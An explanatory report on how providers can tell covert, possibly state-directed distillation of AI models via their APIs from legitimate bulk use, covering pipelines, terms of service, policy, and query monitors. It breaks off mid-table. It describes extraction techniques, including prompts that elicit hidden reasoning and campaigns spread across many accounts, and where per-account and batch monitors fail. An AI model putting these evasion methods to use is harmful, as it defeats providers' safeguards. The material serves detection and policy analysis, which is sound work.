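# Telling state-directed distillation of AI models from ordinary synthetic-data generation

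## What distillation is and what has to be told apart

Distillation means training one artificial-intelligence model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger and stronger. Leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Outsiders can also distil a commercial model if they can send it prompts through its application programming interface (API), which lets other programs use the model. They save the answers and train their own model on them. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and US security agencies all accused Chinese laboratories of doing this covertly and on a large scale.

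Covert copying is hard to tell from ordinary business because many customers collect model answers in bulk. These answers are called synthetic data, which is text that a model generates and someone stores for training, software testing or another purpose.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, distinguishes authorized from adversarial distillation in its *Issue Brief* (2026). The *Issue Brief* counts distillation as authorized when it happens inside one company or under a permissive licence for an open model. It describes "adversarial distillation" as the work of a malicious actor, often involving covert or indirect access and often breaking the developer's terms. Neither of those two features is strictly required, so the description depends on malice, which a provider (the company that serves a model to customers) cannot determine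 from server logs. "Covert distillation" is easier to apply if it means distillation that breaks the provider's terms and hides who is doing it.

### From prompts to a trained student

A developer who owns the teacher can train the student on the teacher's internal states or on the probability it gives to every possible next word, while outsiders get only the text the teacher produces. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) calls these situations "white-box" and "black-box" respectively. Distilling a model such as GPT-5 through an API is black-box distillation.

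The operator first assembles prompts that exercise the ability it wants, such as solving hard math problems or fixing faulty code, then sends them to the teacher and stores each prompt with its answer. The small academic study *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) trained students on only 4,000 teacher answers, collected with a cap on length and reduced randomness in the teacher's wording.

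The next step is to filter out answers that are wrong, repetitive or badly formed. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, reports that Alibaba researchers described refining and scoring GPT-4 and GPT-4o responses before training smaller Qwen models on them. In a letter to a US House committee, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI also listed large-scale data cleaning as one stage of the pipelines it attributes to Chinese companies.

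The last step is training, and the usual method is supervised fine-tuning, which *SODA* (2026) describes as the dominant approach when only text is available. The quantity to minimise, as *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) sets it out, is in substance:

L = − Σ log P(next token of the teacher's answer | the prompt, the answer so far)

A token is a word or a piece of one, P is the probability that the student assigns to it, and the sum runs over every token of every stored answer. L falls as the student assigns higher probability to the tokens in the teacher's answers. The experimenters with the 4,000 answers froze the student's existing parameters and trained a small set of added ones, which takes less computation than training the whole student.

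Distillation can require few answers. Some researchers have produced highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The Straits Times reports that a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model and ended up with 10,750 bilingual examples for further training of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The campaigns alleged by Anthropic ranged from 150,000 to 13 million exchanges, each consisting of one request and its answer. Because distillation has no characteristic size, a rule that flags only enormous volumes would miss projects like the one in Shanghai.

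Sources disagree about how much a student model gains from distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that distillation needs a teacher that already exists, so it cannot directly push the best models further. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from a think tank that favours sanctions, nonetheless cautions that the teacher's outputs can interact unpredictably with what the student has already learned and do not always improve it. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that other models' outputs help with post-training, which refines a model for particular tasks, but that the large pretraining runs that build its basic abilities still depend on computing power. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two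 people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, including engineering, algorithms and data. Public evidence does not yet establish how much distillation has helped any particular laboratory.

### What the collected outputs are for

In the simplest use, the student learns from the stored answers to produce similar ones. Examples are more valuable when they include the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before or with its answer. Providers usually hide the full trace from customers, so an operator has to ask for a substitute. Anthropic says that DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out. The Frontier Model Forum describes a less direct method, in which the operator submits a draft chain of reasoning, asks for a critique and learns from the corrections how the teacher would have proceeded.

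Outputs can also serve reinforcement learning, where the student attempts tasks and learns to favour the kinds of attempt that score well. The operator can give the teacher a marking scheme and the student's attempts, then use the teacher's grades as the reward. The student may then improve without copying any of the teacher's text. The operator may instead use the teacher to write the tasks, because reinforcement learning needs large numbers of distinct ones. Anthropic reports prompts intended to generate tens of thousands of them. The Frontier Model Forum lists another variant, in which teacher and student answer the same prompts, a separate program learns to tell their answers apart, and the student trains until the program no longer can.

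Grades and exercises do not look like copied answers, so a detector built to find long, polished solutions leaving the provider's servers would miss a stream of short scores.

### Why one request looks like any other

The provider sees the prompt, the account, the time and some data about the connection, but not the filtering and training that happen afterwards on the customer's own machines. Anthropic gives a sample prompt similar to ones it says it saw at scale. It instructs the model to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights grounded in real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. Thousands of office workers could send the same prompt. Anthropic says it stood out because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability. The Frontier Model Forum likewise cautions that every method on its list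 also has benign uses, which makes detection a significant technical challenge.

Knowing that a customer trains models would not be enough to distinguish state-directed distillation from ordinary synthetic-data generation either. Researchers routinely fine-tune small open models on reasoning traces from the leading commercial ones and publish their methods. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), which proposes a defence against distillation, acknowledges that these pipelines are academically productive but also embody the threat it addresses. A published project and a hidden one can send the same prompts and run the same training code. They differ in permission, identity and, for some purposes, government involvement.

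### Four questions

A judgement about a suspicious pattern of use therefore breaks into four:

1. Is this use producing training data?
2. Do the provider's terms allow it?
3. Which organisation runs it?
4. Does a state direct it?

The Shanghai project shows that these questions can have different answers. It plainly produced training data, since the researchers wrote a paper about it. Whether they had permission is less clear. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of outputs to develop competing models, subject to exceptions, and somebody would have to decide whether a university's further training of Qwen falls under the restriction. The university team was the operator, although the model it improved belongs to Alibaba, so identifying the student model does not establish who collected the data. The Chinese government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation in industry but do not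 instruct companies to distil American models. State direction can also occur without any training data, for example if a ministry openly bought access to test its own software.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in April, keeps some of these distinctions. It defines a "model extraction attack" by both purpose and permission, as unauthorized querying to build or improve another model that gets around access controls, uses fraudulent credentials or breaks terms that specifically prohibit it. The definition excludes training that the terms allow. Purpose "may be inferred from the totality of circumstances", including volume, coordination between accounts and a match with another model's development timeline. A separate provision calls for an assessment of which government agencies have given the operators material assistance.

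State assistance is a weaker claim than state direction, and official accusations can allege even less than assistance. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) attributes the campaigns to six companies, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness, even if confirmed, would not show that Beijing gave instructions.

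### Who needs the answers

To decide what to do about an account, a provider often only needs to know whether the customer's use is permitted. If a customer is breaking the terms, the provider may restrict or close the account without learning who the customer is. Identity matters more where access depends on it, as with Anthropic, which does not offer Claude commercially in China. When the provider gets it wrong, a customer loses a working service, perhaps halfway through a research experiment.

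Governments considering sanctions need to name an organisation. In the United States, the most likely first instrument is the Entity List, a register of foreign parties to whom exports require a licence. A party can be listed if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, as IAPS explains. This test does not require state direction, and neither does the House bill, which can cover a company because its headquarters are in China. Washington could therefore sanction a laboratory without answering the fourth question, but would need an answer before protesting to Beijing that it ordered the copying. The evidence for such designations often includes classified intelligence, which Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes as legally durable but potentially opaque to the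 public, so a company listed by mistake may struggle to learn why. As of October 2026, Washington had listed nobody over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*.

Parties to an international agreement limiting AI training would face a different version of the problem. No such agreement exists, but there are detailed drafts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Other proposals set the threshold for a ban as high as 10²⁷ FLOP, according to the comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

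Distillation falls well below all of these limits. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. If the Shanghai team's 10,750 examples are assumed to contain 2,000 tokens each, training a 72-billion-parameter student on them once would take about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, around a thousandth of the level at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring. The student's original training took vastly more compute, so much depends on whether the rules count only the new run or all earlier training as well.

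*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a version of this within a single developer, which could train a teacher above the threshold, never deploy it, and sell a distilled student that falls below the threshold. A state could do the equivalent with a foreign teacher. The draft by Scher and colleagues would leave today's models in use, including some that took more computing power than it would permit for a new one. A state that lacked such a model could approach its abilities by sending it prompts, without a training run large enough to draw inspectors. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, the state would only be catching up, but the other parties may have thought they had ruled that out. Those parties would care about the fourth question more than anyone, since their complaint would be against a government.

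### How often a marker misleads

In most cases, these decision-makers will have no direct proof, only markers, which are observable features of use that are more common in one kind of customer than in another. Three terms describe how far a marker can be trusted. A false positive is a legitimate customer, or group of customers, flagged as a campaign, meaning one operator's coordinated collection of outputs. The base rate is the share of all monitored accounts that belong to campaigns. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a marker is among campaign accounts than among legitimate ones.

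An invented example shows how the base rate and the likelihood ratio interact. Suppose a provider monitors a million accounts and 100 of them belong to campaigns, a base rate of one in 10,000. Suppose also that some marker, such as heavy use of the model for grading, appears in 80% of campaign accounts and 1% of legitimate ones. Its likelihood ratio is 80, but it would flag 80 campaign accounts and 9,999 legitimate ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would belong to a campaign.

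If a second marker of the same strength is independent of the first, it would still flag 64 of the 80 campaign accounts and only about 100 of the legitimate ones. But markers often share a cause. A firm that tests its own chatbot every night may do a lot of grading and also send thousands of near-identical prompts at the same hour, so the second marker rules out almost none of these firms.

Outsiders cannot redo this calculation with real numbers because Anthropic reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts but did not publish how many accounts it monitors or how many legitimate customers its detectors flagged.

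A likelihood ratio also applies to only one question. Requests for written-out reasoning may be many times more common among people building training sets than among other customers, yet equally common in a state's campaign and a private laboratory's. The likelihood ratio for state direction would then be one, so these requests would not be evidence for or against it.

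## What ordinary customers do at scale and what they are allowed to do

An investigator has to know what legitimate customers do before weighing any marker. Anthropic says that the prompts in the campaigns it reported differed from normal usage in volume, structure and focus, but it gives no figures for normal use. Many ordinary jobs are also large, repetitive and narrow. How they look in a provider's logs depends mostly on how each job works.

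### Testing, sorting and grading

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that developers put to a model to measure its abilities. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam published in 2020, has about 14,000 test questions in 57 subjects, and OpenAI later commissioned translations into 14 languages. Running every translation once takes about 197,000 requests. By comparison, according to Computer Weekly, Google reported a campaign of just over 100,000 prompts that it said aimed to replicate Gemini's reasoning in non-English languages "across a wide variety of tasks".

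Benchmark runs and state-directed distillation would both cover many subjects in many languages, and a benchmark run can set off a monitor built to catch unusual queries. But a benchmark run typically comes from one or two accounts, uses one template, finishes within hours or days, and recurs when a new model comes out. The provider can also check the questions against published tests, but this does not work for companies' own private benchmarks.

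Labelling can produce far more requests. Suppose a retailer wants to sort two million customer reviews by topic. Its program runs day and night from a single account, sending the same instructions two million times with a different review at the end, and gets back a word or two each time. That would be 13 times the traffic that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. One-word answers are of little use to an operator who wants worked solutions, but they are what someone would collect to train a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories.

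Developers also use one model to grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Suppose a team compares each night's version of its customer-service chatbot with the previous one on 1,000 questions, judging three criteria separately. Grading models can favour whichever answer comes first, so the team repeats every comparison with the order reversed. It sends 6,000 requests a night, at about the same hour and with the same marking scheme each time. After 25 nights, the total reaches 150,000, the number of exchanges Anthropic counted for DeepSeek, some of which also involved grading against a marking scheme.

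The provider cannot see whether the scores go into a quality report or into training, but repeated questions suggest a quality report. The chatbot team keeps returning to the same 1,000 questions, whereas a laboratory that uses grades as a training reward usually needs a steady supply of new tasks and several attempts at each. This clue is weaker when a company often updates its test questions.

Software teams ask models for test data, such as invented invoices, patient records or customer complaints. The requests arrive in bursts before a release, usually from one company account, and share a template in which only a few details change. The team wants varied, realistic results, as does an operator generating tasks for reinforcement learning.

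Safety testers probably look more like attackers than any other legitimate group. They may send hundreds of rewordings of a forbidden request to see which ones the model answers. Anthropic caught one operator telling Claude to "output your prior reasoning verbatim" in a supposed debugging session, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). A researcher checking whether a model leaks its hidden reasoning would write much the same prompt. Testers may also use several accounts, to compare how the model treats different users or because the provider has closed the first one.

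### Coding agents

A coding agent is a program that lets a model work on software in a loop. The model reads a file, proposes a change, runs a test and receives the result, and each step is a new request. One repair can take dozens of requests, and a programmer can leave several agents running overnight. A company with 500 programmers who each generated 200 requests a day would reach 13 million requests, the number Anthropic attributes to MiniMax, in 130 working days.

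The subject matter would also overlap, since Anthropic says MiniMax targeted agentic coding and tool use. Long hours and high volume are therefore poor evidence against a customer that writes software.

Agents also make unrelated customers look alike, because each agent attaches the same instructions, written by its developer, to every request. Thousands of unrelated accounts then send the same opening paragraphs, some of them around the clock. A detector that groups accounts by shared templates would put them together unless it had been configured to ignore the text that comes with popular tools.

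### Customers who openly build training data

Some legitimate customers collect answers to train models. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $500 generating 52,000 instructions and answers with an OpenAI model for a dataset called Alpaca. They restricted the dataset to non-commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms barred using its models' output to develop competing models.

Academic researchers typically send their requests over a few days or weeks, from one laboratory's account or several students' accounts, and then stop. Their prompts often cover many topics and ask for full reasoning, so individually they may look more like a distillation campaign's prompts than any other legitimate customer's do. The clearest difference is that researchers publish what they did, but they may publish months after the provider has had to decide whether the traffic is legitimate.

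Anthropic says that operators most commonly set up fraudulent accounts through its pathways for education, security research and startups, and that it has strengthened verification there. Real students, security researchers and founders must now pass the same checks.

Providers also sell distillation as a service. A customer stores a large model's answers and uses them to fine-tune a smaller model that the provider hosts. The provider's logs contain a period of heavy collection followed by a training job in the same account. This is the easiest case to clear of suspicion, because the provider can see both models. But nothing technical stops the customer from saving a second copy of the answers and training another model elsewhere.

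### What the main terms forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to build competing models, but their wording and exceptions differ.

OpenAI bars businesses and developers from using output "to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services", except for a "Permitted Exception", according to a reseller's May 2026 copy of its agreement with them. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the current agreement to 1 January 2026. Under the definition of the exception in the May 2025 version, customers may train models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", provided they do not distribute or sell those models, and may fine-tune models that OpenAI offers for that purpose.

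Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (dated 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*) bar customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic expressly approves. Customers also may not support anyone else's attempt to do so. The contract has no exception for classifiers, but a separate help page lists several kinds of model that customers may train.

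Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, effective 23 March 2026, forbid using the service "to develop models that compete with the Services" or trying to "extract or replicate" any component of it. Google's earlier *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) were stricter. They ruled out developing any "machine learning models or related technology", which would have covered the retailer's review sorter.

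Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, often come with far looser conditions. Inkling, an American open-weight model, carries the Apache 2.0 licence (Willison, 2026, *Inkling*). That licence, written for software and dated January 2004, lets anyone "reproduce, prepare Derivative Works of" and distribute the licensed work, including commercially. It does not restrict the use of a model's outputs to train other models. Someone who runs such a model on their own computers also leaves no requests in its developer's logs, so the developer would have no traffic to detect even if it objected.

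Whether a use is allowed depends on how customers access the model as well as on their purpose. OpenAI's consumer terms of 1 January 2026 forbid users to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". A student who writes a script to save answers from a personal ChatGPT subscription breaks that rule even if the student never trains a model on them, though the same script could run legitimately through the API. OpenAI's business agreement also bans trading API keys and circumventing usage limits. A research group that opened extra accounts to finish an experiment sooner could break the terms, and would look more like a distillation campaign, even if it did no distillation.

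### Where the terms are unclear

Suppose a company trains a small classifier on a commercial model's labels to route patients' messages to the right clinic. If the commercial model is OpenAI's, the company can rely on the exception as long as it keeps the classifier in-house. Once it sells the classifier to hospitals, the exception no longer applies, and the question becomes whether a message router competes with OpenAI. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines "compete" in its agreement. Google gives the Gemini API and Google AI Studio as examples of services a model must not compete with, but these examples do not make clear how close the competition has to be.

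Anthropic's guidance on training models with Claude's outputs is ambiguous. *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, as it stood in July 2026, says that customers may train models that do not compete with Anthropic's, including tools for sentiment analysis, content categorization and summarization. But it also says that customers need written permission to train or develop AI models, and it lists "Using Outputs as training targets for models" among the prohibited uses. A classifier trained on Claude's labels uses outputs as training targets. The examples suggest that Anthropic would accept the message router, but a cautious company would ask for written permission first.

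Read literally, the bans also cover uses that involve no copying of answers. If a startup building a general chatbot uses an OpenAI model only to grade its progress, it is still using output, the grades, to develop a competing model. Anthropic's clause is wider because it covers access "to build a competing product or service". It could apply to a programmer who asks Claude to fix the training software for a rival model. Either use may breach the contract without being distillation.

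OpenAI and Anthropic both assign ownership of outputs to the customer. Hartford's *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* argues that the customer can therefore release them under an open licence, and that OpenAI's restrictions do not pass to whoever receives the data. On this view, someone could download the dataset and train a rival model on it without having agreed to OpenAI's terms.

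The ban on supporting third parties in Claude's terms might apply to someone who publishes its outputs, but developers on the forum Hacker News disagreed about this in 2026. Several thought that an independent third party could train on the published outputs as long as the publisher had not helped it. Either way, the provider would see only the publisher's requests, and the publisher might have no interest in building a model.

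Under the contracts, customers bear most of the losses from a mistaken suspension. Anthropic can require customers to verify their identity and use, and can suspend access if it "reasonably believes" that they are breaking the restrictions. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice but accepts no liability for losses that a suspension causes. A hospital whose message router stopped working because of a suspension would have little to claim, even if Anthropic later agreed that the use was permitted.

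### Training on other companies' outputs outside China

The best-documented recent case outside China is Inkling, a model released in July 2026 by Thinking Machines Lab, the American company led by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company built the model from scratch but, in the final training phase, used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Tom's Hardware, citing the South China Morning Post, instead says this data was used early in training.

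Thinking Machines Lab's own public *Training Data Documentation* is much less specific. It confirms that the company "generates and uses synthetic data" but does not name the models that produced it. Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in the document.

This distillation crossed company and national borders, but nothing in the reports suggests that it was covert. Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 for anyone to download, so Thinking Machines did not need false accounts to use it. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the accompanying paper, says that the release was meant to support research and "real-world applications".

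Inkling also shows how a model can pick up a teacher's habits indirectly. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of collecting 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. If that is right, and if some of them were used to train Kimi K2.5, Inkling may have picked up traces of Claude although its developer never sent Claude a prompt. Ordinary web data can have the same effect. Commenters on Hacker News pointed out that public code repositories now contain software that Claude wrote, and that AI companies train on public code. A resemblance between two models is therefore weak evidence that one developer queried the other's model.

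One case cannot establish how common the practice is. Large American companies disclose much less about their training data than academics do, so their silence is poor evidence of whether they do it. Training on another developer's outputs seems to be normal when the teacher model is open. How often Western companies train on closed models' outputs, against the terms, is unknown.

### Whether the accusers object to a standard practice

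When Anthropic made its accusations in February 2026, critics pointed to its own copyright disputes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, described the reaction as notably sceptical. Five months earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. Music publishers are also suing Anthropic, and OpenAI faces copyright cases over its training data.

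Computer Weekly reports that Anthropic, in its defence against the music publishers, argued that it could not license enough text to train a model like Claude "at any price". A laboratory that cannot buy permission to train on Claude's answers could make a similar argument. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed materially from their own, but had received no reply by publication.

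The charge of hypocrisy has some merit, but it doesn't help determine whether a particular set of accounts belongs to a campaign. The claim that distillation is standard practice is more relevant, because it would make the behaviour itself unremarkable. Anthropic partly agrees, calling distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", but it objects that the three laboratories used fraudulent accounts and evaded its ban on commercial access from China. Thinking Machines did neither, nor does a university that queries a model under its own name.

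The distinction in this reply is real, but it doesn't cover everything the providers object to. Anthropic's terms would also bar a rival that signed up under its own name and paid its bills from using its models to train a competing chatbot. In that case the objection would be to competition, and the critics' comparison with books and music would be harder to dismiss.

The regional ban also makes a false identity weaker evidence of distillation, because a Chinese company that only wants a coding agent has to hide who it is too, often by going through a reseller. A false identity shows that a customer is breaking the access rules, but the provider needs evidence from the requests themselves to show that the customer is also collecting training data.

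### Legitimate uses compared

The profiles below describe typical cases, and one customer may fit several. The last column applies to customers in permitted regions.

| Use | Typical look in the logs | Position under the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of requests; one template; one or two accounts; short runs that recur with new models | Generally allowed; unclear if the results guide a competing model |
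| Labelling and classification | Up to millions of requests; identical instructions; very short answers; any hour; usually one account | Labelling allowed; training a classifier on the labels depends on the provider and on whether the customer sells it |
| Grading by a model | Thousands of requests a night; fixed marking scheme; regular hours; one account | Allowed for ordinary products; apparently barred if the grades help develop a competing model |
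| Test-data generation | Bursts before a release; one template with changing details; one company account | Allowed for testing software; barred for training a competing model |
| Safety testing | Bursts of reworded hostile prompts; sometimes several accounts | OpenAI bars bypassing its safety measures, so testers may need permission |
| Coding agents | Many requests per task, day and night; standing instructions shared by unrelated accounts; one account or thousands | Allowed for ordinary software; unclear for work on a competing model |
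| Academic datasets | Thousands to tens of thousands of requests; varied topics; full reasoning; a few accounts for days or weeks | Depends on whether the resulting model competes and, with Anthropic, on whether publishing the data supports a competitor |
| Distillation sold by the provider | Heavy collection followed by a training job in the same account | Allowed while the student stays on the provider's service |
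| Distillation from a downloaded open-weight model | No requests in the developer's logs | Allowed under Apache 2.0; other licences vary |

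## Flagging unusual queries

A provider receives too many requests to read, and a single request is rarely enough to identify distillation. Automatic monitors therefore examine many requests together and raise an alarm when the requests depart from normal use. The oldest designs examine each account separately. Newer ones compare a whole batch of traffic with past traffic, or look for groups of accounts whose requests have shifted in the same direction.

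### Watching each account separately

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early general-purpose monitor for image classifiers rather than language models. People who copied a classifier usually had few real images, so they generated artificial ones by changing earlier images in calculated steps. The monitor checks for the unnaturally regular spacing this produces. For each new image from a client, it measures the distance to the nearest earlier image that the model put in the same class. In ordinary use, these distances roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, while generated images produce spikes at particular distances. Once a client has sent more than 100 images, the monitor computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic W, which lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the distances depart from a bell curve. It raises an alarm when W drops below a chosen threshold.

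The right threshold depended on the model's task. Juuti and colleagues simulated 30 legitimate clients, each sending 6,000 images. A threshold of 0.96 produced no false alarms for a model that recognizes handwritten digits, but a model that recognizes traffic signs needed a threshold of 0.87 to avoid them, and at that level the monitor missed one of four attacks. A threshold of 0.94 caught that attack but also set off many false alarms on series of photos like those a self-driving car takes as it approaches a sign, because such photos are repetitive.

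PRADA's method does not carry over to language models. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, applied its original rules to text, and the rules flagged 51.6% of legitimate users' streams and 49.0% of attackers' streams. The likelihood ratio was about 0.95, so an alarm gave almost no evidence of whether a stream came from an attacker.

PRADA examines one client at a time, a limit that Juuti and colleagues acknowledged in 2018. Even a better statistic would face this limit, because a campaign that uses hundreds or thousands of accounts may send no more queries from each than an ordinary customer would.

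### Comparing a batch of traffic with the past

Liu and colleagues propose testing a batch of requests, which they call a traffic window. The window can come from one account, several accounts or the whole service. A sentence encoder, a small model that gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, turns each request into such a list, or vector. The detector then compares the vectors in the new window with vectors from past legitimate traffic, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

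MMD²(X, Y) = [1 / m(m − 1)] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / n(n − 1)] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / mn] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

X is a batch of m request vectors, x₁ to xₘ, and Y is a batch of n request vectors, y₁ to yₙ. The function k scores the similarity of two vectors, giving 1 if they are identical and values closer to 0 as they move apart. The first term is the average similarity between different requests in X, and the second is the same average for Y. The third subtracts twice the average similarity between a request in X and one in Y.

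If both batches come from the same mix of topics, requests are as similar across the batches as within them, and the result is close to zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.3 within a batch of past traffic, 0.5 within a new batch that concentrates on one subject, and 0.25 between the two. The result is then 0.3 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.3, even if no single request looks odd.

The score of a new window is its average MMD² against 20 batches drawn at random from past traffic. To set the threshold, Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of past legitimate batches and took the 95th percentile of the results. The provider therefore needs only past traffic it trusts, not examples of campaigns.

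A threshold at the 95th percentile should flag about 5% of legitimate windows, but in the main experiment it flagged 0.3%. This is probably because the threshold comes from single comparisons, while each new window is judged by an average of 20, which varies less by chance. When Liu and colleagues used one comparison per window, the false-positive rate rose to 5.3%.

The experiment used 14 pairs of query collections. Each pair matched queries from one published extraction method with normal traffic to the model it targeted. One pair compared machine-generated medical questions with medical questions people had asked a chatbot. Others compared text derived from Wikipedia with film reviews or news stories. The detector examined requests in windows of 1,500. It flagged every window made up entirely of campaign traffic and about six of 2,100 legitimate windows. When campaign traffic made up 10%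 of a window, the detector caught 93.7% of those windows. At 5%, or 75 requests, it caught 59.0%.

The 59% is an average of very different results. At a 5% share, the detector caught every window in two of the pairs but only 4% of windows in two others, where the campaign's Wikipedia text resembled the normal questions. In one of the pairs with perfect detection, the campaign sent reading-comprehension questions inside a fixed template, while normal users sent the questions without one. The detector may have responded largely to the template, which many legitimate customers also use.

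Larger windows improve detection. In a separate test on five pairs, detection at a 5% share rose from 1.2% with windows of 100 requests to 74.4% with windows of 1,500. But a larger window can take longer to collect and may mix more customers. The alarm applies to the whole window, so when a window contains many accounts, the provider still has to work out which of them sent the unusual requests.

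The normal traffic in these tests was also much more uniform than a commercial provider's. In 13 of the 14 pairs, it came from an academic dataset built for one task, so it might, for example, contain only film reviews. A general-purpose service receives a mix of film reviews, medical questions and broken code. Some of its legitimate customers also send queries that cover as narrow a range as those of any distillation campaign.

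The past traffic used as a reference may also contain campaign queries. When Liu and colleagues mixed 1% campaign queries into the reference collection and recalculated the threshold, the false-positive rate did not change. At 5%, the detector flagged 62.7% of legitimate windows because legitimate traffic no longer resembled the contaminated reference. A provider that had overlooked a large campaign for months could therefore investigate its ordinary customers.

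### Looking for accounts that move together

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, considers a harder case, in which a campaign uses many accounts and the provider has failed to link them through payment, network or device data. The provider can only examine what each account asked. Khilar's monitor searches once a week for a group of accounts whose requests are unusual when taken together.

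The method first turns each account's requests into a topic fingerprint, a vector that records which subjects the account keeps returning to. It then adjusts the fingerprint for the previous four weeks of traffic. After this step, an account with a typical mix of requests looks like random noise, however popular its subjects are, and only departures from the usual mix remain.

The monitor next compares every account with every other. In the most robust version, the entry for two different accounts a and b in a large table is

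R(a, b) = (yₐ · y_b) / (|yₐ| |y_b|)

where yₐ and y_b are the adjusted fingerprints after subtracting that week's average. This is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if both accounts have departed from normal in exactly the same direction, around 0 if their departures are unrelated, and negative if they are opposed. Khilar sets the entry for an account with itself to zero. Otherwise a single person who asks only about chemistry homework could dominate the table without coordinating with anyone.

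If all the accounts acted independently, the table would contain only chance similarities, and random-matrix theory predicts how strong a pattern these can produce. A group that has shifted together adds a stronger one. The table's leading eigenvector, a list of weights with one for each account, shows which accounts contribute most to the strongest pattern, and the monitor takes the heaviest of them as its candidate group G. It scores the group as

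T(G) = log S_coarse(G) − log S_fine(G)

S measures how tightly the group's requests cluster compared with independent requests, which have an S of 1. The coarse version detects requests on the same broad topic, while the fine version detects near-duplicates. A group therefore scores high if its requests concentrate on a topic without closely repeating each other.

Khilar set the threshold by computing the same score for whole weeks in the past. This preserves the ordinary coordination that the monitor has to tolerate, which is destroyed by the common shortcut of shuffling requests or accounts at random to estimate the scores that chance produces. Thresholds also become outdated. Khilar set some using early weeks, aiming for false alarms in 1% of cases, but they produced false alarms in 12% of later weeks that contained no campaign.

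The data came from WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT, and Khilar treated each scrambled internet address as one account. Khilar developed the monitor on 24 weeks of the log. Repeatedly adjusting a method on the same weeks tends to make it look better than it is, so Khilar then froze every setting and ran the monitor once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. In the simulated campaign, 50 accounts together sent about 1,640 math problems a week, taken from a public training dataset, and each account sent about as much as a typical user.

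Three versions of the monitor caught this campaign in 86%, 97% and 100% of weeks, with false alarms in just under 2% of tests. A detection counted only if the monitor raised an alarm with the campaign present and did not raise one on the same accounts without it. Results were similar with another sentence encoder. In the development weeks, monitors that examined accounts one at a time caught the campaign at most 1% of the time.

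When the basic version of the alarm fired in the development weeks, it flagged only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts, but 94–100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign. Those accounts would give a human reviewer a good place to start, provided the group was in fact a campaign.

### A shift of topic, not distillation

Khilar's most important finding is that the monitor detects a coordinated shift of topic, whatever its purpose. In the development weeks, Khilar simulated legitimate groups running GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level math problems, from three or ten accounts. These runs set off the basic version of the monitor in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as distillation did. It rarely flagged a campaign that collected answers to instructions on many subjects, such as those in the Alpaca dataset, or a run of the equally broad MMLU benchmark.

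| Who sends the requests | School-level math | Many subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated campaign | Alarm in 79–93% of weeks | Alarm in 1% of weeks |
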